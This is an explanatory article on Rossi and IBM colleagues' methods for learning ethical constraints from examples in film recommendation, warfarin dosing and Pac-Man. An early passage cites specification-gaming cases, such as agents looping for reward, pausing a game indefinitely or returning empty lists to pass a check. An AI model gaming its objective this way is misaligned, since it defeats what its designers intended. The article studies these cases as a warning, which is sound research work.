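# Francesca Rossi's work on teaching AI agents ethical behavior from examples

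## The problem and the ideas behind the two methods

In 2018 and 2019 the computer scientist Francesca Rossi and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, published two methods for teaching software agents ethical limits from examples. In both methods, the agent learns by collecting reward, a number it receives after each action. It also learns a behavioral constraint, a limit on what it may do that is separate from its reward, such as "no horror films for teenagers". The agent infers this limit from examples of acceptable behavior rather than from a written rule, and weighs it against reward when it acts. The group tried the first method on film recommendation and drug dosing, and the second on the video game Pac-Man.

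### People and papers

Rossi's earlier research was on constraint reasoning, the branch of AI concerned with finding solutions that meet stated requirements, and on preferences, the branch concerned with representing what people would rather have. She had taught computer science at the University of Padova for two decades when a year at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute turned her towards ethical questions, according to IBM's profile *Francesca Rossi*. She then joined IBM while on leave from Padova. In an interview with ACM (2019), a professional society for computing, she said her job as IBM's AI Ethics Global Leader included leading research on value alignment, the effort to keep AI systems' behavior in line with human values.

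Nicholas Mattei worked with Rossi on all of these papers and moved from IBM to Tulane University while they were coming out. Djallel Bouneffouf of IBM also worked on both methods and had already published on the bandit algorithms they use. Avinash Balakrishnan of IBM is first author of the film and drug-dosing work, and Ritesh Noothigattu of Carnegie Mellon University is first author of the Pac-Man work, which has nine authors.

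The papers overlap, and some came out more than once:

- July 2018: Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation*, demonstrated the film recommender at IJCAI, an international AI conference, in Stockholm.
- September 2018: the group posted two preprints. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, set out the first method. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, set out the second, under a title that the group later dropped.
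- Early 2019: the AAAI conference accepted the first method as Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, presented it.
- August 2019: Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, brought the Pac-Man work to IJCAI. This is a five-page short version of an article in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*. The same journal also carried a version of the bandit work, by Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019), in *Using multi-armed bandits to learn ethical priorities for online AI systems*.

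### Limits that nobody wrote down

The general argument behind both methods comes from *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018), a short position paper that won a Blue Sky award at AAAI 2019. Rossi and Mattei point out that people rarely decide by preference alone. Someone who loves rich food may still follow a doctor's diet, and a driver in a hurry may still obey the speed limit. In each case, a second source of guidance takes priority over the person's preference. An agent that maximizes reward has no second source unless its designers supply one, and the more freedom it has in how it reaches a goal, the more likely it is to do so in a way that people object to.

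As evidence, they cite a list of "specification gaming" cases that researchers at DeepMind collected, in which an agent meets its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. One agent in a boat-racing game went in circles, hitting the same reward targets, instead of racing properly. Another paused its game indefinitely so that it could not lose. A sorting program always returned an empty list because the evaluation counted an empty list as sorted.

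These cases are a good warning, but they differ from the ones Rossi's group went on to test. The boat agent failed at the race its designers had in mind, and a better reward might have fixed it. In the group's cases, two people want different things from the same agent, even though the reward is measured correctly. A thirteen-year-old who loves horror films rates them highly, but a parent objects when the recommender offers them. In the medical example of Balakrishnan and colleagues, a doctor may want a support system to hold back a drug that typically works, because of its effect on the patient's quality of life. The method therefore keeps separate signals for the constraint and the user's response, and the designer sets how much each one counts.

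### Why examples

Researchers in machine ethics distinguish top-down approaches, where people write explicit rules for the machine, from bottom-up ones, where the machine learns right and wrong from examples. Rossi had worked on both. Her top-down work, with Andrea Loreggia, Mattei and Kristen Brent Venable, used CP-nets, which are compact sets of conditional preference statements such as "if the car is a convertible, prefer red". One CP-net holds the user's preferences and a second holds the ethical priorities. The program measures the distance between the two and follows the user's preferences unless the distance exceeds a threshold. If it does, the program goes through the user's ordering of the options until it reaches an acceptable compromise.

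This is attractive because anyone can inspect the statements and the size of the conflict is a number. But someone must first state the ethical priorities explicitly. Mattei told VentureBeat in July 2018 that where there are vast amounts of data, "you can't always write down exactly all the rules". Older filters let a user block a named outlet or a category of news. A parent's sense of which films suit a particular child is hard to reduce to categories, but the parent can mark some films as fine and others as unsuitable when setting up the child's account.

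There is also a technical reason. Balakrishnan and colleagues found no existing method for an agent that learns constraints only from examples and then acts without its teacher. They note that existing algorithms could handle the problem if the constraints were known and the agent received feedback on them with every recommendation. Other algorithms already covered constraints that work like a known budget. A parent will not sit beside the child and grade each suggestion, so the agent has to learn the limit beforehand and then apply it without correction.

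This argument is strongest for limits that are hard to write down. The Pac-Man limit is easy to write as a rule, "do not eat ghosts", so that test can show whether an agent recovers a limit from demonstrations, but it cannot show that demonstrations succeed where rules fail. Mattei also saw a difficulty when there is no separate teacher, because adults who set limits on their own viewing can undo them. He told VentureBeat, "if you can express them, you can also override them".

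Examples also don't settle whose ethics the agent should learn. Rossi and Mattei list this as an open problem because cultures disagree, principles change over time, and it is unclear whether human values even suit machines, which lack guilt and empathy. When an agent learns from examples, the question becomes who should provide them. IBM Research (2019), in *Building ethically aligned AI*, called the learned constraints "deontologic", meaning duties that hold whatever the payoff. That description is in some tension with both methods, which include a setting that lets reward outweigh the constraints. In practice, the constraints are strong preferences, and they become duties only if the designer turns that setting all the way in their favor.

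### Reinforcement learning and its inverse

The Pac-Man method uses a standard model of decisions made over time, which can be illustrated with a robot cleaning a flat. A *state* is everything that matters for the next decision, here the robot's position and which tiles are dirty. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as moving one tile or vacuuming. A *reward* is the number the robot receives after an action, say +10 for cleaning a dirty tile and −1 for each move. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the robot takes in each state, such as "vacuum if this tile is dirty, otherwise head for the nearest dirty one".

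*Reinforcement learning* is the search, by trial and error, for a policy that collects a high total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies two steps ahead is worth 8.1 now. Noothigattu and colleagues use a version called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Suppose the estimate for some move is 4. The robot makes the move, receives a reward of −1, and arrives in a state where the best available action has an estimate of 10. This suggests the move is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is 4 more than the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the algorithm adds a tenth of that gap, so the estimate becomes 4.4. During training the robot also takes occasional random actions to learn about moves it would not otherwise try. Pac-Man has too many states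 for a table of such estimates, so the researchers compute Q as a weighted sum of a few features of the state and action, and each correction adjusts the weights.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. Suppose a person steers the robot by hand for several sessions and always takes it around the nursery, although the way through is shorter. The algorithm records these sessions as sequences of states and actions. It assumes that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of features:

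reward = w₁ × (tile cleaned) + w₂ × (move made) + w₃ × (nursery entered)

The designer chooses the features, and the algorithm has to find the weights. Weights of +10, −1 and −50 would make the detour the best route, so they fit what the person did. The algorithm calculates how often each feature occurs on average in the demonstrations, counting later occurrences less. It calculates the same averages for the policy that would be best under a candidate set of weights, and looks for weights that bring the two sets of averages close together. The 2004 algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, which Noothigattu and colleagues describe, returns several candidate sets of weights, and the designer chooses among them by looking at the policies they produce.

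This construction has two weaknesses. If the designer had left out the feature "nursery entered", no number of demonstrations could have taught the robot that limit directly. Also, a weight of −500 on the nursery would produce the same detour as −50, so the demonstrations show that the person avoids the room but not how large the penalty should be. The size of the penalty matters when a method adds the learned reward to another reward and trades one off against the other, as the Pac-Man method does.

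### Bandits, Thompson sampling and regret

A bandit problem is simpler, because the agent's choice does not affect which situation comes next. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must decide which arm to pull. In a *contextual bandit*, the learner first sees a description of the situation, called the context, then picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. A film service that recommends a comedy sees how the viewer rates it, but not how the viewer would have rated a western. The learner therefore has to divide its choices between arms that have done well so far and arms it knows little about.

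Both methods assume that the expected reward of an arm is a weighted sum of the entries in the context, with separate unknown weights for each arm. Say the context has two entries, one that equals 1 if the viewer is a teenager and one that equals 1 at the weekend. A horror film with weights 0.6 and 0.2 then has an expected reward of 0.8 for a teenager on a Saturday and 0.2 for an adult on the same day. In the first method, the arms are options such as films or drug doses. In the Pac-Man method, the two arms are entire policies. One is a reward policy, trained only to collect points, and the other is a constraint policy, learned from demonstrations. At each step of the game, a contextual bandit that the researchers call the orchestrator decides which policy acts.

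These bandits choose arms by *Thompson sampling*. For each arm, the algorithm keeps a bell curve of plausible weights, centered on its current best estimate and wide where it has little data. Each round, it draws one random guess from each curve, calculates the reward each guess predicts in the current context, and plays the arm with the highest predicted reward. It then uses the actual reward to update that arm's curve.

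The arithmetic is simplest when the context is a single entry that always equals 1. The best estimate for an arm is then its total reward divided by the number of plays plus one, and the width of its curve shrinks with the square root of that number. A comedy with 99 plays and a total reward of 60 has an estimate of 0.6, and a documentary with 3 plays and a total reward of 2 has an estimate of 0.5. If the curve of an untried arm has a width (standard deviation) of 1, the comedy's curve has a width of 0.1 and the documentary's 0.5. Although its estimate is lower, the documentary gets the higher guess in about 42% of rounds, so the service keeps trying it. With more plays its curve narrows, and if it really is the worse film, the service will mostly stop recommending it.

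*Regret* measures how much less reward the agent collected than the best choices would have given. If the best film would have earned 0.9 in each of ten rounds, and the agent three times picked one that earned 0.6, its regret is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Researchers usually judge a bandit algorithm by how slowly its regret grows. This works poorly for an agent with a behavioral constraint, because regret ignores whether a choice was allowed. If a parent asks the agent not to show the film a teenager would have rated highest, the agent adds to its regret by complying. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore need a second measure, the behavioral error, which is the number of times the agent broke the constraint.

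## Film recommendation and drug dosing with constraints learned from examples

Balakrishnan and colleagues' method, Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling (BCTS), separately learns which options earn reward and which ones a teacher permits. It learns both through Thompson sampling, which picks options by drawing random guesses from current beliefs. BCTS then combines the two using a weight, σ_online, that the designer sets.

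### How the agent learns and chooses

The agent starts with a teaching phase of N queries. In each query, it sees a context and picks an arm, and the teacher answers 1 if that choice is allowed and 0 if not. The agent uses these answers to estimate how likely the teacher is to allow each arm in a given context. These estimates form the constraint policy, written μ^e. The teaching phase is therefore an ordinary contextual bandit problem in which the teacher's answer replaces the reward.

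Then the teacher leaves and the online phase begins. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent sees a new context.
2. For every arm, it draws one guess at the reward and one guess at the permission.
3. It gives each arm a score, σ_online × reward + (1 − σ_online) × permission, and plays the arm with the highest score.
4. It sees the reward for that arm and updates its reward beliefs. Its permission beliefs stay as they were when teaching ended.

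At σ_online = 1 the agent follows only reward, and at 0 it follows only the learned constraints. The paper's notation can mislead because one symbol stands for both the teacher's approval and the violation that the agent should minimize. The score only makes sense if 1 means "allowed", which is also how Balakrishnan and colleagues used the symbol in their 2018 demonstration, where the agent maximizes it.

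In the film experiment, the contexts are films and the arms are viewers, so in each round the agent receives a film and decides whom to recommend it to. Suppose it receives a horror film and the viewers are a teenager and an adult. The agent estimates a reward of 0.9 and a permission of 0.1 for the teenager, and a reward of 0.6 and a permission of 0.9 for the adult.

| σ_online | Teenager's score | Adult's score | Who gets the film |
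|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.825 | Adult |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Adult |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.675 | Teenager |

The teenager scores 0.3 higher than the adult on reward and 0.8 lower on permission, so the choice flips where 0.3 × σ_online = 0.8 × (1 − σ_online), at about 0.73. If the adult disliked horror and had an estimated reward of 0.2, the choice would flip at about 0.53. Whether a given setting enforces a limit therefore depends on how strongly the reward favors breaking it.

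If the permission estimates were exactly 1 for allowed arms and 0 for forbidden ones, any σ_online below 0.5 would rule out violations as long as some arm was allowed. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a forbidden arm could score at most σ_online and an allowed one would score at least 1 − σ_online. How close the agent comes to ruling out violations depends on how sharply it has learned to separate the two kinds of arm.

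### Two theorems about regret

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove two upper bounds on regret, the reward lost compared with the best choices. Their first theorem states that, with high probability, the regret after T rounds is at most

σ_online × A(T) + (1 − σ_online) × c × T × D

Here A(T) is a bound for ordinary contextual Thompson sampling, c is a constant, and D measures how far the constraint policy is from the policy that would earn the most reward. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2013) provided A(T), the first theoretical guarantee for the contextual version of the algorithm. Ignoring logarithmic factors, A(T) grows like T^((1+z)/2), where z is a parameter between 0 and 1. With z = 0.2, doubling the number of rounds multiplies A(T) by about 1.5, so the average regret per round falls as the agent learns.

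The second part doubles when the number of rounds doubles. It disappears only if σ_online is 1 or the two policies agree, for example because the parent allows exactly the films the child likes best. This growth is reasonable because an agent that gives up some reward in every round to respect a limit keeps losing reward for as long as it runs.

The formula's general shape is more useful than its details, because the printed version has errors. D contains the sum of the two policies' weights, but the paper's explanation requires a difference. A(T) also contains the factor γ × ln(1/γ), where γ is the chance that the bound fails. That factor shrinks towards zero as γ does, so asking for enough certainty would make regret almost vanish.

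The second theorem compares the agent with a different best policy, an ideal mixture of reward and permission in which reward has weight σ*. Complying with the constraint is then no longer a loss in itself, and the bound grows more slowly than T. But the bound rises too little when a designer picks a σ_online far from σ*, because it has no term for the gap between the two weights that grows in proportion to T. An agent with σ_online = 0 never uses what it learns about reward. If the ideal mixture put all its weight on reward, this agent could lose the same amount in every round, and its regret would grow in proportion to T. The theorem therefore seems to hold only if the two weights match, which is not one of its stated assumptions.

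Neither theorem limits the number of violations, which a parent would want to know. For related problems, Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) later bounded both the regret and the total size of the violations in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*. Both bounds grow roughly with the square root of T. If the learner is given one safe action at the start, it can avoid violations altogether with high probability. However, their learner gets a noisy reading of the constraints after every action, whereas BCTS is meant for situations where nobody is there to provide one.

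### The film experiment

The film data came from MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million ratings. The researchers kept the 100 users who had rated the most films and the 1,000 films with the most ratings, and filled in the missing ratings with predictions based on similar users. Each film's context was a list of its genres. MovieLens had no ages for these users, so the researchers assigned each user an age band at random, in proportion to US Census figures.

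The data also contained no judgments about which films suited whom, so the researchers invented a table that marked each genre as allowed or forbidden for each of seven age bands. A film was ruled out if any of its genres was forbidden, so if the table barred horror for viewers aged 12 to 17, it barred horror comedies too. The agent never saw this table. Its teaching queries covered 200 of the films, and it then made 50,000 recommendations using films it had not asked about.

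For comparison, another agent received the rules outright and considered only allowed choices, though it still had to learn what each viewer liked. The learning agent chose which viewer to ask about in each teaching query either by Thompson sampling or at random, and the researchers tested both methods. These are the results with 100,000 teaching queries, averaged over five runs. Regret is the average per recommendation.

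| σ_online | Regret, random queries | Violations, random queries | Regret, Thompson queries | Violations, Thompson queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 | 0 | 0.284 | 489 |
| 0.25 | 0.222 | 4.6 | 0.220 | 542 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 | 0.206 | 734 |
| 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 | 0.201 | 2,413 |
| 1 | 0.181 | 27,654 | 0.171 | 22,900 |
| Rules given outright | 0.229 | 0 | 0.207 | 0 |

With random queries, the agent that followed reward alone broke the rules in 55% of its recommendations. At σ_online = 0.5, the rate was 0.4% and regret was only slightly higher. This is the best evidence in the paper that an agent can learn a limit from examples and respect it with little loss of reward. Balakrishnan and colleagues also write that the agent made no errors at 0.25 and collected more reward than the agent with the rules, but their table shows 4.6 violations at that setting, which is still very few.

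The lead over the agent with the rules is less certain. That agent's results should not depend on the number of teaching queries, since it needed none, yet its regret ranges from 0.207 to 0.229 across the paper's film tables. The difference of 0.007 at σ_online = 0.25 is much smaller than that spread of 0.022. The difference at 0.5 is larger, about 1,800 units of reward over the whole run, and 212 violations cannot account for it because each one earns at most 1. The learned permissions may have steered the agent towards fewer viewers, so that it wasted fewer rounds on poor matches, but the paper does not examine this.

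The test's design helps explain why obeying the rules reduced the agent's performance so little. The agent received a film and chose among 100 viewers. If a teenager was not allowed to see a horror film, the agent could usually find an adult who would enjoy it. A real film service starts with a viewer and chooses a film, so a teenager who mostly likes horror could lose more from the same rule.

The researchers were surprised that random queries taught the agent better than Thompson sampling. With Thompson sampling, violations at σ_online = 0 fell from 787 after 5,000 queries to 224 after 75,000, then rose to 489 after 100,000. With random queries, they fell from 177 to zero. Thompson sampling probably did worse because, even during learning, it favors viewers for whom a "yes" is likely, which reveals little about where the limits lie. A "no" does no harm during teaching, so the agent has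 no reason to avoid one.

The 100,000 queries are also far more than any parent would answer. With 200 films and 100 viewers there are only 20,000 possible questions, so the agent asked each one five times on average. The results with 5,000 random queries, or 50 per viewer, are more realistic. The agent then broke the rules 258 times at σ_online = 0.25 and 646 times at 0.5, which is still at most about 1% of recommendations.

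The experiment cannot show how well the method would work with a real parent's judgment, because its rules were invented and depended only on age and genre. The agent saw the genres and kept separate estimates for each viewer, so it had all the information it needed to recover the rules. A parent might instead object to a particular scene or theme, and if the context does not describe it, more examples will not help much.

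### The warfarin experiment

Warfarin is a widely used drug that prevents blood clots, and the right dose is hard to find. The context was a list of 39 patient features, such as age, sex and other medicines. The agent could choose a low, medium or high dose, and it earned a reward for choosing correctly. The researchers then added an invented constraint. They gave patients two extra features at random and supposed that warfarin would seriously reduce the quality of life of anyone who had both. For these patients, the agent was only allowed to choose a fourth option, "no dose".

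The table shows the results for 20,000 patients after 50,000 teaching queries.

| σ_online | Regret, random queries | Violations, random queries | Regret, Thompson queries | Violations, Thompson queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.732 | 136 | 0.759 | 93 |
| 0.25 | 0.523 | 183 | 0.522 | 2,705 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 4,173 | 0.380 | 4,941 |
| 0.75 | 0.368 | 4,989 | 0.368 | 5,049 |
| 1 | 0.370 | 5,111 | 0.368 | 5,142 |
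| Rules given outright | 0.527 | 0 | 0.528 | 0 |

These figures differ from those in the paper's text, where Balakrishnan and colleagues report about 1,500 errors at σ_online = 0.25 and nearly 20,000 at the other settings. Their tables show a figure close to 1,500 only for 5,000 Thompson queries, and no setting comes near 20,000. The agent that followed reward alone erred on about 5,100 patients, roughly a quarter of the total, as one would expect if each extra feature occurred in half the patients and the agent gave warfarin to everyone.

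Obeying the constraint substantially reduces the agent's reward in this test. The agent with the rules had an average regret of 0.527, against 0.370 for the agent that followed reward alone. If a correct dose earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the reward-only agent found the correct dose for 63% of patients. Withholding the drug from a quarter of all patients then lowers the average reward by about 0.25 × 0.63 ≈ 0.16, which is almost exactly the gap between the two agents. Better learning could not close this gap, because the patient is fixed and the only allowed choice earns nothing, whereas in the film test the agent could pass a film to another viewer. Balakrishnan and colleagues called these constraints "orthogonal to the rewards" in their 2018 preprint, but corrected this in the published version to say that the two overlap.

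With random queries and σ_online = 0.25, BCTS had nearly the same regret as the agent that had the rules, and it broke the constraint for fewer than 1% of patients. But at σ_online = 0.5, which worked well for films, it gave warfarin to most of the patients who should not have had it. Perfect permission estimates would have prevented this, so the agent must have learned the constraint only approximately.

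One probable cause is that BCTS estimates permission as a weighted sum of features. The constraint applies only when two features occur together, and a weighted sum cannot reproduce this exactly unless the context has an entry for the combination. Without that entry, each feature has to lower the estimate on its own, so the action looks partly forbidden for patients with one feature and partly allowed for patients with both. The researchers themselves mention that the large number of patient features can make it hard for a bandit algorithm to settle on good estimates.

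Thompson queries caused a further problem at σ_online = 0.25, where more teaching made the agent less safe. Violations rose from 765 after 10,000 queries to 2,705 after 50,000 and 4,752 after 75,000. At σ_online = 0, they stayed below 100 over the same range. The agent had evidently learned that "no dose" was the better choice for these patients, but perhaps not by how much. Thompson sampling stops querying an option once it looks slightly worse than another. That slight difference in permission is enough when permission alone determines the choice, but not when reward counts for a quarter of the score. An agent that adds permission to reward therefore needs to learn the size of the difference as well as its direction, and random queries seem to provide that information more reliably.

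### Setting the weight when the teacher has left

BCTS leaves the choice of σ_online to a person. In the film demonstration, a parent set it with a slider, according to VentureBeat's *IBM researchers train AI to follow code of ethics*. The same setting can produce very different violation rates in different tasks. At 0.5, with random queries, the agent broke the rules in fewer than 1% of film recommendations but with about a fifth of all warfarin patients. To find a safe setting, someone has to count violations at several settings. The researchers could do this because they had written the rules themselves, but a parent who teaches by example because the rules are hard to write down has no such list to check against.

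The agent cannot discover the problem on its own either, because after teaching ends its only feedback is rewards, and a forbidden recommendation that the child enjoys still earns one. The constraints it learned also stay the same as the child grows up.

As a partial remedy, the demonstration let users add new examples and highlighted the features of each film that counted most towards reward or towards the constraint, so a parent could see why the system had made a choice and correct it. For future work, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed letting the agent ask the teacher questions during the online phase. The agent would then no longer act entirely without its teacher, as originally intended, but answering a few well-chosen questions would be much less work for a parent than grading every recommendation. Rossi told VentureBeat that the team had also tried examples that expressed priorities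 instead of a plain yes or no.

A bandit also evaluates each choice separately. It can learn that one film is unsuitable for a child, but it cannot represent a limit on how many films the child watches in a row, or on an action that is harmless now but causes problems later. Rossi said the team planned to extend the work to constraints on sequences of actions.

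## Pac-Man with a switch between two policies

In Pac-Man, each move changes what the agent can do next, whereas the film and drug-dosing tests treated each choice as separate. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore taught their agent from recordings of whole games instead of individual yes-or-no answers. The agent had to infer, without being told, that it should not eat ghosts.

### The game and the hidden rule

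The researchers took their rules from the Pac-Man project of Berkeley's AI course. Pac-Man moves through a maze of 97 dots while ghosts roam around and try to catch it. The rewards are:

- +10 for eating a dot
- +500 for winning, which means eating every dot
- −500 for running into a ghost, which ends the game
- +200 for eating a "scared" ghost
- −1 for every step

Ghosts become scared when Pac-Man eats one of two capsules in the corners of the maze. For the next 40 frames they move at half speed and Pac-Man can eat them. An eaten ghost returns to the center box and is dangerous again.

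No agent can score more than 2,170 points in this maze. The dots are worth 970, winning adds 500, and eating ghosts can add 800, but the game takes at least 100 steps and each step subtracts a point. An agent that never eats a ghost can score at most 1,370, so the hidden rule against eating ghosts lowers the maximum score by more than a third.

### Learning the two policies

The agent learns two policies before it learns to switch between them. The researchers trained the reward policy, π_R, by running Q-learning on the game's own rewards. Its features included whether a move would eat a dot and the distances to the next dot, the nearest scared ghost, and the nearest dangerous ghost. Over 100 games, π_R averaged 1,675.86 points, with a best score of 2,144. Since no agent can pass 1,370 without eating ghosts, π_R must have eaten at least 1.5 ghosts per game on average.

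The constraint policy, π_C, started from demonstrations. The researchers would have preferred human players, but for simplicity they trained a separate program to play instead. This demonstrator learned from the game's rewards plus a penalty of −1,000 for each ghost it ate. The researchers then recorded 100 of its games, giving each move a 3% chance of being random to imitate human error. Dice's *How Pac-Man Might Make Artificial Intelligence Even Smarter* wrongly says that human players controlled these games.

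The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to look for a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behavior. They gave the algorithm four features, which were dots eaten, game won, ghosts eaten and game lost. They rescaled the learned weights so that their absolute values added up to about 1,210, the total for the game's own weights. The last column below shows the weights rescaled this way and rounded.

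| Event | Game's reward | Demonstrator's training reward | Learned weight | Learned weight, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot eaten | +10 | +10 | +0.00284 | +2.7 |
| Game won | +500 | +500 | +0.05507 | +53 |
| Ghost eaten | +200 | −800 | −0.97059 | −930 |
| Game lost | −500 | −500 | −0.23434 | −225 |

Finally, the researchers trained π_C with reinforcement learning on the rescaled reward. Over 100 games, it averaged 1,268.52 points and ate three ghosts in total (0.03 per game).

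The algorithm found the right rule but was much less accurate about how much the rule matters. For the demonstrator, eating a ghost was 1.6 times as bad as winning was good, but in the learned reward it is almost 18 times as bad. A perfect game without ghosts earns about 317 points under the rescaled weights, so one ghost cancels out nearly three perfect games. The same thing happened when the researchers checked the algorithm on π_R's own games. It got every sign right but valued a ghost at 116 dots, when the true figure was 20. The researchers considered these weights nearly equivalent to the true ones because they lead to almost the same best policy. That is a fair test of a reward that an agent will use alone, but here the agent also has to weigh the learned reward against the game's own.

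### The orchestrator

The third part of the system is the orchestrator, the contextual bandit that chooses between π_R and π_C at each step. After the chosen policy has made its move, the orchestrator receives a training reward that combines both goals:

λ × (r^C + γV^C) + (1 − λ) × (r^R + γV^R)

Here r^R is the game's reward for the move and r^C is the learned constraint reward. V^R and V^C estimate how much of each reward will follow from the state Pac-Man has reached, and γ discounts those estimates. The user chooses λ, where 1 counts only the constraint reward and 0 counts only the game's reward. This is the reverse of σ_online in the film recommender. A parent can also adjust σ_online with a slider while the system runs, because it enters the score at the moment of choice, but λ shapes what the orchestrator learns, so changing λ means retraining the orchestrator.

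The value terms account for how a choice affects future rewards, which an ordinary bandit ignores. Suppose Pac-Man can eat a dot beside a dangerous ghost or step back. After the step penalty, the immediate reward is 9 points for eating the dot and −1 for stepping back. But if Pac-Man can expect 100 more points after eating the dot and 400 after stepping back, then with γ = 0.9 the totals are 99 and 359, so stepping back is better.

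These terms are only approximate for an agent that switches policies, because each is calculated as if one policy will play the rest of the game. For example, V^R includes points for ghosts that π_R would eat later, even if the orchestrator is about to hand control to π_C.

Noothigattu and colleagues considered two other ways to combine the goals. One was to add the learned constraint reward to the game's reward and train a single policy on the sum. The other was to mix the demonstrations with recordings of π_R and run inverse reinforcement learning on the whole collection. They chose to combine policies instead because an observer can then see which one is acting at each step. Earlier systems gave observers less of this information. Wu and Lin's system learned ethical guidelines from examples but used a single policy, and Laroche and Féraud's picked a policy for a whole episode regardless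 of the current state.

This visibility may reduce performance. The orchestrator can only choose between the two moves its policies propose, and sometimes a third move would be better for both goals. The best single policy for the combined reward would score at least as well on that reward as the orchestrator, since any rule for switching is itself a policy. But a learning algorithm may not find the best policy, so measuring any loss would require a direct comparison, which the researchers did not run.

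π_C already obeys the rule, so it could play the whole game alone. The researchers argue for switching because people may be good at showing what to avoid but poor at scoring points, and because demonstrations may be missing for dangerous or dull parts of a task. An agent that switches might also outscore its teachers while keeping to their rule. These are good reasons in general, but the Pac-Man experiment barely tests them. The demonstrator had trained on the game's rewards and played well, and π_C already scored within about 100 points of the maximum for an agent that eats no ghosts. Switching could raise its score by at most 8% without breaking the rule.

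### A sudden change at one value of λ

The researchers trained the orchestrator for 100 games at each value of λ and then tested it on 100 more. Up to λ = 0.215 the agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why we should expect a jump. Eating a ghost is worth about −930 to the constraint side and +200 to the reward side. If only immediate rewards count, the two cancel when 930 × λ = 200 × (1 − λ), which gives λ ≈ 0.18. Because these amounts are the same for every ghost, the agent should switch from eating every ghost to eating none as λ rises past that value. The calculation leaves out the value terms, which probably explain why the actual threshold was slightly higher.

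In the film test, by contrast, violations rose more gradually as reward was given more weight, because the conflict between reward and permission varied by film and viewer. In a Pac-Man game with ghosts worth different amounts, violations would probably also rise in several smaller steps.

The position of the threshold has no ethical meaning. It depends on the size of the learned penalty, which inverse reinforcement learning estimated badly, and on how the researchers rescaled it. With the demonstrator's true weights, rescaled in the same way, eating a ghost would have counted for about −535 on the constraint side, and the same calculation would put the threshold at 0.27. At λ = 0.25, an agent with the learned weights would leave ghosts alone, while one with the true weights would eat them. A user therefore cannot treat λ as a measure of how much they care about the rule and has to test several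 values, as with σ_online.

### How much the agent worked out for itself

At moderate values of λ above the threshold, the orchestrator learned to play π_R while no ghost was scared, switch to π_C as soon as Pac-Man ate a capsule, and switch back when the ghosts recovered. Pac-Man can only break the rule while a ghost is scared, so it can safely chase points the rest of the time.

The design made this habit easy to find. The orchestrator's context contained only a constant and the distance to the nearest scared ghost, so its prediction for each policy was a straight line over that distance. Two straight lines cross at most once, so the orchestrator could learn little beyond using one policy all the time or switching at a single distance. Noothigattu and colleagues write that they restricted the context "to demonstrate a very interesting behavior". The result does not show that an orchestrator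 could pick out the relevant fact from dozens of others, as it would have to if nobody knew in advance when the rule might matter.

The designers also greatly simplified the inverse reinforcement learning task by including "ghosts eaten" among its four features, so it only had to learn that this feature's weight was negative. The demonstrations made that easy, since a player who wins regularly but almost never eats a ghost is plainly trying not to. Random moves are also a mild form of human error. They are rare and unrelated to the situation, so they tend to average out over 100 games, whereas a person might make the same mistake every time a ghost comes close.

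The experiment mainly shows that the parts of the method work together. An agent can turn recorded behavior into a reward, turn that reward into a policy, and learn when to use that policy. The experiment provides little evidence about limits that the designers did not already have in mind when they chose the features.

The claim of transparency is better supported, within limits. An observer can see which policy is acting and, because the context contains only one distance, why the orchestrator chose it. This helps locate faults. If Pac-Man eats a ghost while π_C is in control, the constraint policy has failed. If π_R is in control, the orchestrator has chosen the wrong policy.

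However, knowing which policy is active does not explain its move. When π_C turns left, it may be avoiding a scared ghost, heading for a dot or escaping from a ghost that has recovered, because its reward covers all three. The researchers concede that the policies may not be interpretable. In Pac-Man, both are weighted sums of a few features, so a patient reader could still work out why a move scored highest. If the policies were neural networks, the only thing a reader could easily tell might be which one was active.

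The researchers' own plans for future work address several of these weaknesses:

- use deep inverse reinforcement learning, so that designers do not have to choose the features by hand
- make the learning robust to errors in the demonstrations
- learn from only one or two demonstrations, perhaps with the help of knowledge and reasoning
- use the fact that different people demonstrate different versions of acceptable behavior
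- blend policies in more sophisticated ways than picking one at each step
- learn λ from demonstrations as well

The last of these would be hard with the present method, because demonstrations from someone who never eats ghosts are compatible with any λ above the threshold. To narrow down λ, the agent would need demonstrations in which people accept a small violation when the gain is large enough and refuse it when the gain is smaller.

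### Whether the agent learned anything moral

The 2018 preprint called the method "interpretable". The 2019 conference version reported the same numbers under the title *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue that the experiment gives no basis for calling the agent's behavior morally right or wrong. Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that compares standards such as morality and self-interest.

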